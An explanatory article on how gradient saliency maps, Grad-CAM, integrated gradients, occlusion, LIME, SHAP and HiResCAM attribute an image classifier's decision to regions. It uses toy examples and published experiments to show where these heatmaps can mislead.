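# Can saliency maps and Grad-CAM show which image region a classifier relied on?

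## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a region of an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "husky" or "tumour". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label using millions of coefficients learned from labelled examples. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision off those coefficients, so researchers have built tools that draw a heatmap, or attribution map, which scores each part of an image by its importance to the classifier's output. The best-known heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that the tool computes them for an already trained classifier without changing how it decides. A gradient saliency map, for instance, uses the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, while Grad-CAM adds up grids of numbers from a layer inside the network.

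In a typical use, a hospital tries out a network that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour". For one scan the answer is "tumour", and the software overlays a heatmap that is red over a pale spot on the left. The doctor concludes that the classifier found the tumour there. That conclusion combines the claims that the content of the red area mattered, that the rest of the scan mattered less, and that the answer would have been different without the pale spot. A heatmap might support all, some or none of these claims. To find out which, we need to know what the classifier computes and what "relied on" means.

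### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides a small window of learned weights across the grid and computes one number at each position. These numbers form a feature map, a grid that shows where in the image one learned pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. Every layer produces many feature maps, and the next layer slides its own windows over them, so later maps can respond to textures, ears or wheels. The network uses the last maps to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's decision.

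Each number in a feature map comes from a limited part of the input, called its receptive field. In a small example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), each number depends on four input values after one layer with 2 × 2 windows, and on nine after a second such layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the general rule for a plain stack of layers. The field's width starts at 1, and each layer adds one less than its window's width, multiplied by the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. Ten layers of 3 × 3 windows that move one pixel at a time give a field 21 pixels wide. If the first layer's windows move two pixels at a time instead, the field is 39 pixels wide.

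In deep networks, a cell's receptive field can be larger than the whole image. The documentation of the *receptive field* library lists a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a common network whose usual input is 224 pixels wide. Pixels outside a cell's receptive field cannot affect its value, as *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out, and pixels inside it may have little effect. The same paper reports that in some networks the part of the receptive field with real influence starts small and grows during training.

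Vision transformers compute the logits differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, 16 pixels wide in one of their main models, and turned each patch into a token, the vector that represents it inside the network. With patches of that size, a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Layers of self-attention then update every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the network computes its logits from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. Since even the first layer mixes tokens from the whole image, a token that started as the top left corner may soon carry information from the bottom right.

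### Reliance, and the changes it allows

A classifier relies on a region of an image if some allowed change to that region would change the output while all the other pixels stay the same. In symbols, if R is the pixels in the region, S is all the other pixels, and f(R, S) is the output, then the classifier relies on the region when some allowed replacement R′ makes f(R′, S) differ from f(R, S).

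*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives a similar definition from the theory of causation, in which Y depends on X if there is some setting of all the other variables where changing X changes Y. Because any setting counts, that definition describes the classifier in general. The definition above keeps the other pixels as they are in the photograph, so it describes a single decision. A classifier can therefore depend on a patch in general without relying on it in a particular picture.

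The definition doesn't specify what counts as the output. Almost any edit to any pixel changes the logit slightly, so if the output is the logit, the classifier relies on nearly the whole image. Using the label as the output avoids this, because most small edits don't change it.

It also leaves open which changes to allow. No choice is neutral, because anyone who "removes" a region has to put something in its place. Take a black dog whose black nose is a cue for the label. Painting the nose black changes almost nothing, so by that test the classifier does not rely on it, but painting it white may flip the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) includes this choice in its definitions as a masking function, which can fill the gap with a constant or with content from another image. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha,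 Cohen and colleagues, 2025) scored ten heatmap methods by blacking out pixels and reports that the trends stayed the same with blur or noise instead. This is some reassurance about averages over many images, but much less about a single scan.

### Necessary, sufficient, and somewhere in between

When people say that a classifier relied on a region, they often mean that the region was necessary or sufficient for the decision. A region is necessary if removing it changes the decision, and sufficient if the decision stays the same when everything else is removed. A region can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

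A region that is sufficient for a label on its own may no longer be sufficient when more of the same photograph is added. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which ResNet-50 labels a whole photograph "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small subset of its pixels on a masked background. Restoring a few more pixels from the original (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. A statement about sufficiency therefore has to specify what surrounds the region.

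Necessity and sufficiency are yes-or-no properties of a decision, whereas a heatmap gives degrees. It seems to report contribution, meaning how much of the score a region accounts for. Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a washbasin shows how much these notions can differ. The network's confidence in "washbasin" is 0.6 for the full picture. A very small region is sufficient for the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, just enough to rank first among a thousand classes. A region can therefore determine the label while accounting for little of the score. A larger region is both sufficient and necessary, and covering it changes the label to "toilet seat". On its own, this region reaches 0.757, which is more than the whole image does, so some of the remaining pixels must contribute negatively to the score.

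There are several ways to measure how much a region contributes to the classifier's score. The most common is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. To calculate it for an image, one adds the regions to a blank image one at a time, records how much the score rises when the region of interest is added, and averages that rise over all possible orders. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) instead gives each pixel a "degree of responsibility", which is zero if the pixel belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

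### Two patches and one cue

These notions can give different answers even for a toy classifier. Let a be 1 if some cue is present in patch A and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for patch B. The classifier outputs max(a, b), the larger of the two. For example, it might be a ladybug detector, and the photograph might have one ladybug on each side.

With both cues present, the output is 1. If we remove the cue from A, the output is still 1 because b is still 1, and the same holds for B. By the definition above, the output relies on neither patch alone, and neither is necessary. Each patch is sufficient, though, because the output is still 1 if we blank out everything except that patch. Only the pair is necessary, since the output falls to 0 when we remove both cues. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the patches can be added. In each order, the first patch raises the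 score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each patch gets a value of 0.5.

The question of which region the classifier used has four correct answers, each under a definition that someone might reasonably hold: neither patch by itself, either one, the two together, or half and half. This is an old puzzle in the study of causation. Chockler and Halpern discuss a dry forest in which two arsonists each drop a match and one match is enough to burn it down. On their account, the cause of the fire is the pair of matches rather than either one alone, because the forest would have survived only if neither had been dropped.

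If the classifier uses min instead of max, its output is 1 only when both cues are present. Each patch is now necessary but not sufficient, the reverse of the max case. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because the patch added last gets all the credit and each patch is last in half of the orderings. Covering one patch would drop the min classifier's output to 0 and leave the max classifier's at 1, yet the two classifiers get identical heatmaps, and both heatmaps report the Shapley values correctly. Better computation can't fix this, because the two values don't contain the information needed to tell the classifiers apart. Someone who wants to know what happens when A disappears has to test that directly.

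### Why a dog, and why a dog rather than a cat

Even with a definition of reliance, the question of which region a classifier relied on may be incomplete. "Why did the classifier predict dog?" and "Why did it predict dog rather than cat?" can have different answers for the same image and network.

Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 4 to each of the logits for "dog" and "cat", while the snout adds 2 to "dog" and nothing to "cat", giving logits of 6 and 4. The fur supplies two thirds of the dog logit, but the snout explains why the answer was "dog" rather than "cat", because it supplies the entire difference. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 88%. Removing the fur's contribution reduces the logits to 2 and 0 but leaves the probability unchanged, so only the logit relies on the fur. This is why *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*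 (2025) distinguishes an explanation of the logit from an explanation of the softmax output, which it treats as contrastive, a weighted comparison with the other classes.

The question being asked also depends on how fine the classes are. Elisha and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights fur texture, which may help explain why a dog is classified as a husky and not a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it is classified as a dog and not a cat. The heatmap does not show which comparison it applies to.

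Standard tools mostly show which regions support a class, not why the network chose that class rather than another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much that matters. For correctly classified images, they drew one heatmap for the network's top class and another for its runner-up, then compared the top 5% of pixels in each. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could not show for three of four networks that the typical overlap was below one half. The maps did differ for the fourth, DenseNet, but not when the researchers took them from a different layer. Heavy overlap is not necessarily an error, because if the same fur raises both scores, faithful maps for both classes should mark it. But a doctor who wants to know why the network preferred one diagnosis to another will learn little from maps that look much the same for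 both.

The same gap appears in explanations that use example images instead of heatmaps. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a set of images meant to show what a network associates with "Alaskan Malamute", but the network gave those images an average score of only 0.14 for that class and 0.37 for "Eskimo Dog". When the method was used to find what separates malamutes from Siberian huskies, the average malamute score rose to 0.50.

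### Convincing maps and faithful maps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They write about language, but the same distinction applies to images.

In their invented example, a text classifier comes with a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions, since they can spot mistakes from the silly-looking maps, but the maps don't explain what the classifier computed. They therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell by inspection whether the map is right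 would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, since those record what the model should do rather than what it does.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, without endorsing it, the field's working assumption behind heatmaps, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that different parts contribute independently. The max(a, b) classifier violates independence because patch A contributes 1 when B is empty and 0 when B is full.

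A heatmap that highlights the dog in a picture seems plausible because people also look at the dog when they judge whether the picture shows one. But a program that always highlights the middle of the frame would hit the object in most ordinary photographs without ever running the classifier. It would produce the same map for a good network, a broken one, and one that responds only to the background. This program would still score well on measures such as the Pointing Game and bounding-box overlap, which check how well a map agrees with objects that people have marked. Elisha and colleagues list these measures separately from measures of faithfulness.

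Williamson and colleagues point to medical networks that relied on text printed on the scan instead of on the disease. This text is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the network is meant to use. A faithful map of such a network would highlight the text and look absurd.

An accurate map that highlights the object doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Suppose patch A shows a husky, patch B shows the snow behind it, and the classifier is again max(a, b), so it outputs "husky" whenever either cue is present. A heatmap that marks only the dog is correct in that the dog is sufficient for the label. But readers will probably conclude that the classifier needed the dog, even though it would also label an empty field of snow "husky".

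## How do saliency maps and Grad-CAM decide what to highlight?

Heatmap values measure different things depending on the method, so two correctly computed heatmaps of the same decision can highlight different places. In the formulas, f(x) is the score of one class, usually its logit, for an image x, and xᵢ is one of the image's pixel values.

### The gradient at each pixel

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived the gradient saliency map from a simple case. If a classifier is linear, its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes derivatives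 during training, finds all of them in one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the map keeps only the largest in absolute value:

saliency of a pixel = max over its colour channels of |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A saliency map is bright at pixels where a tiny change would move the score a lot. Because the map uses the absolute value of the gradient, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

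Sensitivity differs from contribution even in a linear classifier. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10. The score is 1, and all of it comes from x₂, yet the saliency map makes x₁ thirty times as bright as x₂. A method called gradient times input fixes this by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value. The product, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

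So gradient times input treats a pixel value of zero as "removed", and the colour that zero represents depends on how the network's designers scale the pixels. If zero means black, the dog's black nose gets a score of zero no matter how much the classifier relies on it. Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so for a network like theirs zero is close to the average colour.

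### When the gradient is flat

Both methods use only the slope of the score at the actual image, and that slope can be zero where the evidence is strongest. This is called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a tiny network that has two inputs:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and most convolutional networks apply it after each layer. The formula equals min(1, a + b). When a and b can only be 0 or 1, it gives the same outputs as the max(a, b) ladybug detector. With a ladybug in each patch, the score is 1 and a small change to either input leaves it at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the saliency map is blank. With one faint cue, a = 0.5 and b = 0, the score is 0.5 but both derivatives are 1, so the map is bright in both patches, including the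 empty one.

Maps of real networks are rarely blank, because some pixels almost always have a small gradient. Software that rescales the map to full brightness then makes these pixels look important. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, say that flat regions of the network's function make gradients focus on irrelevant features, and give a photograph of a fireboat as an example.

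Softmax can also shrink the gradient, but this does less harm. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. This shrinks every pixel's score by the same factor, so rescaling the map undoes it. Saturation inside the network affects some pixels and not others, so rescaling can't recover the lost scores.

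Gradient times input also has a problem with thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that outputs ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the method gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.1, it gives x a score of 10.1, even though the output is only 0.1. The remaining −10 comes from the unit's built-in constant, which a heatmap doesn't show.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by measuring the slope along the whole way from a baseline image x′, typically a black one, to the actual image x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the score

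(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, this means fading the picture in from black, computing the gradient at each stage, and multiplying each pixel's average gradient by its total change. For the two ladybugs, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until each reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so the average slope is 0.5 and each patch gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the classifier's scores for the full picture and the black one. This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 stages usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise checking the sum and adding stages if it is off.

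The choice of baseline strongly affects the map. Any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets exactly zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so a black baseline again hides the dog's nose. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because someone can alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and traces of the alteration could then appear in the map. They note that an image of pure noise would meet both conditions as well as a black one. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and sometimes to compare several baselines.

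For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the rims of lesions and negative scores inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But each pixel's score is its share of the difference between the network's output for the eye image and its output for a black image. A different baseline image might change the signs.

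Integrated gradients uses a straight path between the baseline image and the input image, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths between them also satisfy completeness and most of the other properties that people want. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

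They also argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer new proofs from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The theorems support one way of dividing a total among the inputs, but they don't show whether a highlighted region was necessary for the prediction.

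DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gets the same 0.5 in a single backward pass. It uses the difference between each unit's value on the image and its value on a reference image, instead of derivatives. In the ladybug network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input and uses 0.5 where the gradient is zero. The drawback is that a DeepLIFT map depends partly on how the network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues show with a small example that two networks with identical outputs on every possible image can get different maps.

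### Guided backpropagation

Raw gradients often look like noise, and one way to get a cleaner picture is to edit the gradient on its way back through the network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced the best-known version, guided backpropagation. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the incoming gradient g back if its own input z was positive, and otherwise passes back zero. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

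pass back g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise pass back 0

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation highlights a pixel only if at least one path from it to the output has only active hidden units and positive derivatives. This removes evidence against the class, but it can also remove evidence for it, because a cue may raise the score by switching off a unit that counts against the class. This happens in the ladybug network. With the faint cue a = 0.5, the true derivative is 1, but the signal is negative when it reaches the ReLU, so guided backpropagation discards it and highlights nothing.

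The edited signal is generally not the derivative of the class score, so you can't use a bright pixel in a guided map to predict how any particular change to the image would affect the output.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works with the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied it to networks with a very simple final part, or head. The head averages each feature map Aₖ over its Z cells, a step called global average pooling, and then adds up the averages with learned weights wₖ:

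f = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Since the order of the sums doesn't matter, we can add over the feature maps first. This gives one number per cell, (1/Z) Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j), and these numbers form the heatmap. AlexNet and VGG have more complicated heads, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the heads and retrain the networks to use CAM on them. This lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points in most cases, and the heatmap describes the retrained network rather than the original.

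*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to calculate a weight for each feature map, so the classifier doesn't have to be rebuilt. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, written row by row as A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. A₁ might respond to snouts and A₂ to whiskers, which count against "dog". The logit for "dog" is mean(A₁) − mean(A₂) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

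1. **Choose a layer.** The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to offer the best compromise between meaning and location. This discards everything about how the earlier layers turned pixels into these cells.
2. **Average each feature map's gradient.** The weight of map k is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j). Every cell of A₁ has a derivative of 1/4 and every cell of A₂ has −1/4, so the weights are 0.25 and −0.25. Averaging discards where in the map the derivative was large or small, which costs nothing here because all four are equal.
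3. **Form the weighted sum.** Σₖ αₖAₖ = [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]]. This discards which patterns produced a cell's total. If strong evidence for and against the class fell in the same cell, they could cancel and leave a zero, as if the cell were empty.
4. **Apply ReLU.** The map becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and the counter-evidence disappears.
5. **Enlarge to image size.** Interpolation blends neighbouring cells into a smooth picture. The VGG and AlexNet maps in the original paper have 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth edges hide how coarse the measurement is.
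6. **Normalise.** Dividing by the largest value makes the hottest spot 1. This discards the strength of the evidence. Feature maps ten times weaker would give a logit of 0.05 and exactly the same picture.

After step 4, the example's heatmap is the same as it would be without the whiskers, although the logit would then be 1 instead of 0.5. A doctor looking at such a map can't tell whether any region counted against the finding. As a partial remedy, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and draw a second map. In the example, this map is [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], so the two maps together recover what the ReLU removed, as long as the software doesn't normalise them separately.

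The Grad-CAM paper justifies the ReLU by saying that cells with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. In its 2016 test on ImageNet, removing the ReLU raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. But that test compares the maps with boxes that people drew around the objects, so it is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. The case for using the last convolutional layer is similar, since maps from shallower layers located objects less well.

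Grad-CAM separates classes better than guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one class and the dog for the other. They also multiplied the two maps together, pixel by pixel, to get a sharp, class-specific map called Guided Grad-CAM. Shrikumar and colleagues note that this combined map misses negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

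### What the Grad-CAM map adds up to

Before the ReLU, the cells of the example's map sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the logit. This holds for every network in which the chosen layer feeds straight into global average pooling and then a linear layer. In such a network each cell of map k has the derivative wₖ/Z, so the average is also wₖ/Z, and adding up the weighted maps reproduces the logit, apart from any constant that the linear layer adds. Grad-CAM and CAM are then the same method. (The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives the weight as wₖ, and its appendix explains that the factor 1/Z drops out in normalisation.)

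ResNet-50 has a head of this kind. The original VGG does not, because several fully connected layers follow its feature maps and can treat the same pattern differently depending on its position. Averaging the gradient then loses information. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight cells that the head does not use. The variant HiResCAM avoids the averaging.

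For a pooled linear head, the map before the ReLU is about as good as an explanation can be. Setting the top left cell of A₁ to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. Occluding cells, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and Shapley values would all give the same numbers, because the cells' contributions to a linear function don't interact or saturate.

This decomposition is over feature cells, but the doctor is looking at pixels. Each cell's value is the output of many non-linear layers, and its receptive field may cover the whole photograph, as it can in ResNet-50. Suppose the top left cell of A₁ responds to a snout only when the dog also wears a collar. Its value is 4 · min(p, q), where p is 1 if there is a snout in the top left and q is 1 if there is a collar in the bottom right. The decomposition over cells is still exact and still gives the top left cell a contribution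 of 1. But if we cover the collar and leave A₂ unchanged, the cell drops to 0 and the logit drops to −0.5, even though the finished heatmap shows nothing at the collar.

Software enlarges the map and lays it over the photograph as if each cell's value depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. This is often roughly right, because distant pixels in a receptive field tend to have little influence, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Dividing a cell's value among pixels raises all the earlier difficulties again, including saturation and the choice of a baseline.

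### Covering parts of the image

The most direct method avoids gradients and feature maps altogether. An occlusion map covers a patch R, runs the classifier again, and records the change in the score:

occlusion score of R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Zeiler and Fergus used this test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It comes closer to the definition of reliance than the other methods described here, because it makes one allowed change to one region and measures the effect on the score. But it doesn't detect redundancy. Each of the two ladybugs gets zero, so the map doesn't show that the score depends entirely on the pair.

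The size and colour of the patch also affect the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 because those maps looked both sharp and smooth. A covered image may resemble nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score could drop for that reason alone. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a solid-coloured square on a microscope slide is an artefact that looks like no tissue and distorts the scores. The method is also slow, because centring a patch on every pixel of a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 runs of the classifier, while Grad-CAM takes one forward and one partial backward pass.

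Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing it with occlusion maps, which show how much the classifier's score drops when each patch of an image is covered. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the patches in the same order. The correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for CAM, which supports their 2016 conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. But 0.254 is still low, so Grad-CAM's ranking was a poor guide to which patches would lower the score when covered.

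LIME and SHAP cover many combinations of regions instead of one at a time. LIME divides the image into n regions, blanks out random subsets and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores:

f ≈ c + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is blank, and the fitted coefficients φᵢ form the heatmap. The fit gives more weight to samples that resemble the original image, and this weighting can determine the heatmap. The ladybug picture has four possible samples, which score 0 if both patches are blank and 1 otherwise. If all four samples have equal weight, each patch gets 0.5. If the sample with both patches blank has zero weight, the other three all score 1, so each patch gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues made the general point that LIME may sample only the flat part of the function, where the score doesn't change.

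SHAP is a family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. If v(S) is the score with only the regions in S visible, region i gets

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i. Computing the sum exactly for pixels is infeasible. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so even one order takes 10,000 runs, and there are 10,000! orders. Software therefore groups pixels into larger regions, samples a few orders or uses a shortcut. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), for example, uses DeepLIFT as an efficient approximation. Two SHAP heatmaps of the same decision can differ because of the grouping, the sampling or what fills the blank regions.

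Attention rollout applies only to transformers. In each self-attention layer, a matrix W records how much every token draws on every other token. Rollout averages W over the layer's parallel attention units, mixes in the identity matrix I because each token also carries over its own previous content, and multiplies the layers together:

rollout = ½(W_L + I) · … · ½(W₂ + I) · ½(W₁ + I)

The row for the extra token that produces the logits gives one score per image patch. Each score estimates how much of that patch's token reaches the end of the network, assuming that only attention matters and ignoring what the tokens contain and what the other layers do to them. Rollout doesn't use the class score either, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, it produces the same map for both labels.

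## Can a heatmap highlight a region the classifier cannot see?

Grad-CAM can put its hottest spot on a region the classifier cannot see, meaning that no change to the region, however large, alters any of the classifier's outputs. This can happen because Grad-CAM averages the gradient across each feature map.

### How averaging moves the heat

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has a single feature map of 2 × 2 cells, A = [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. The head multiplies each cell by its own weight and adds up the products to get the logit. With the weights [[2, 0], [0, 0]], the logit is 2 · 1 + 0 · 3 = 2. The bottom right cell has the largest value, perhaps because there is a dog in that corner, but its weight is zero, so changing its value from 3 to 0 or to 300 would leave the logit at 2.

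The derivative of the logit with respect to each cell is the cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives, which gives (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

Grad-CAM map = 0.5 · A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]

The map assigns its highest value to the cell that the classifier does not use. The map's values happen to add up to 2, the correct logit, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

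Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

HiResCAM map = Σₖ (∂f/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching cells. In the example, this gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]], with all the heat on the cell that produced the score. If a network ends in one fully connected layer, these products are the terms the layer adds up, so a HiResCAM map of the last convolutional layer sums to the logit, apart from the constant. Draelos and Carin prove this and warn that the guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers or to maps taken from earlier layers.

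The error can also occur when the weight isn't zero. Suppose the bottom right weight is −0.5, so that the dog in that corner counts against the class. The logit is now 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the average derivative is 0.375. Grad-CAM gives [[0.375, 0], [0, 1.125]], so the dog appears to be the strongest evidence for the class. HiResCAM gives [[2, 0], [0, −1.5]] before the ReLU.

In 2020, Draelos and Carin measured the size of this error in trained networks. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that both ended in one fully connected layer without average pooling, then calculated the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each Grad-CAM map and the cells' actual contributions. The average distance was above zero for all 20 classes in both networks, and for the ResNet it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily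 zero, because for such networks its map is the same calculation as the cells' actual contributions.

People nevertheless tended to find the Grad-CAM maps better focused. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, without saying which method had produced each map, and asked which highlight was more focused on the named object. Workers chose Grad-CAM more often for 18 of the 20 classes. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with outlines people had drawn around the objects. Averaging tends to spread the heat over more of the object, which makes the map more plausible but less faithful.

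Grad-CAM's averaged map is sometimes less plausible than HiResCAM's. In two chest CT examples from Draelos and Carin, a network had predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because it seemed to rely on the wrong organ.

### A network with a blind band

In 2024, Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the same failure in a realistic network, built so that part of the image could not affect its output. They started from VGG16, a convolutional network with several fully connected layers at the end, and removed its last pooling step, so that the final feature maps had 14 × 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they held all the weights on the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. They then traced which pixels could still affect the output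 through the top five rows, and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not.

The blind network's first answer on ImageNet photographs was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The right class was among its top five answers 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre.

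To test whether a map would wrongly highlight an animal in the band, the researchers made two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. Each STACK-MIX image joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class, which leaves a visible seam. For STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that one animal was mostly inside the band. Because the classifier cannot see the band, a faithful map should leave it blank in both sets.

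Their measure is the share of the map's L2 norm that falls in the band:

μ = √(sum of squared map values in the band) / √(sum of squared map values in the whole image)

The table gives 100 · μ, averaged over the images, with the spread after the ± sign. All the methods listed combine feature maps from a convolutional layer and differ mainly in how they weight those maps.

| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
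|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | positive gradients, rescaled using higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | gradient averaged with more weight on active cells | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | score when the feature map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
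| Opti-CAM | weights that maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | main direction of variation among the feature maps | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

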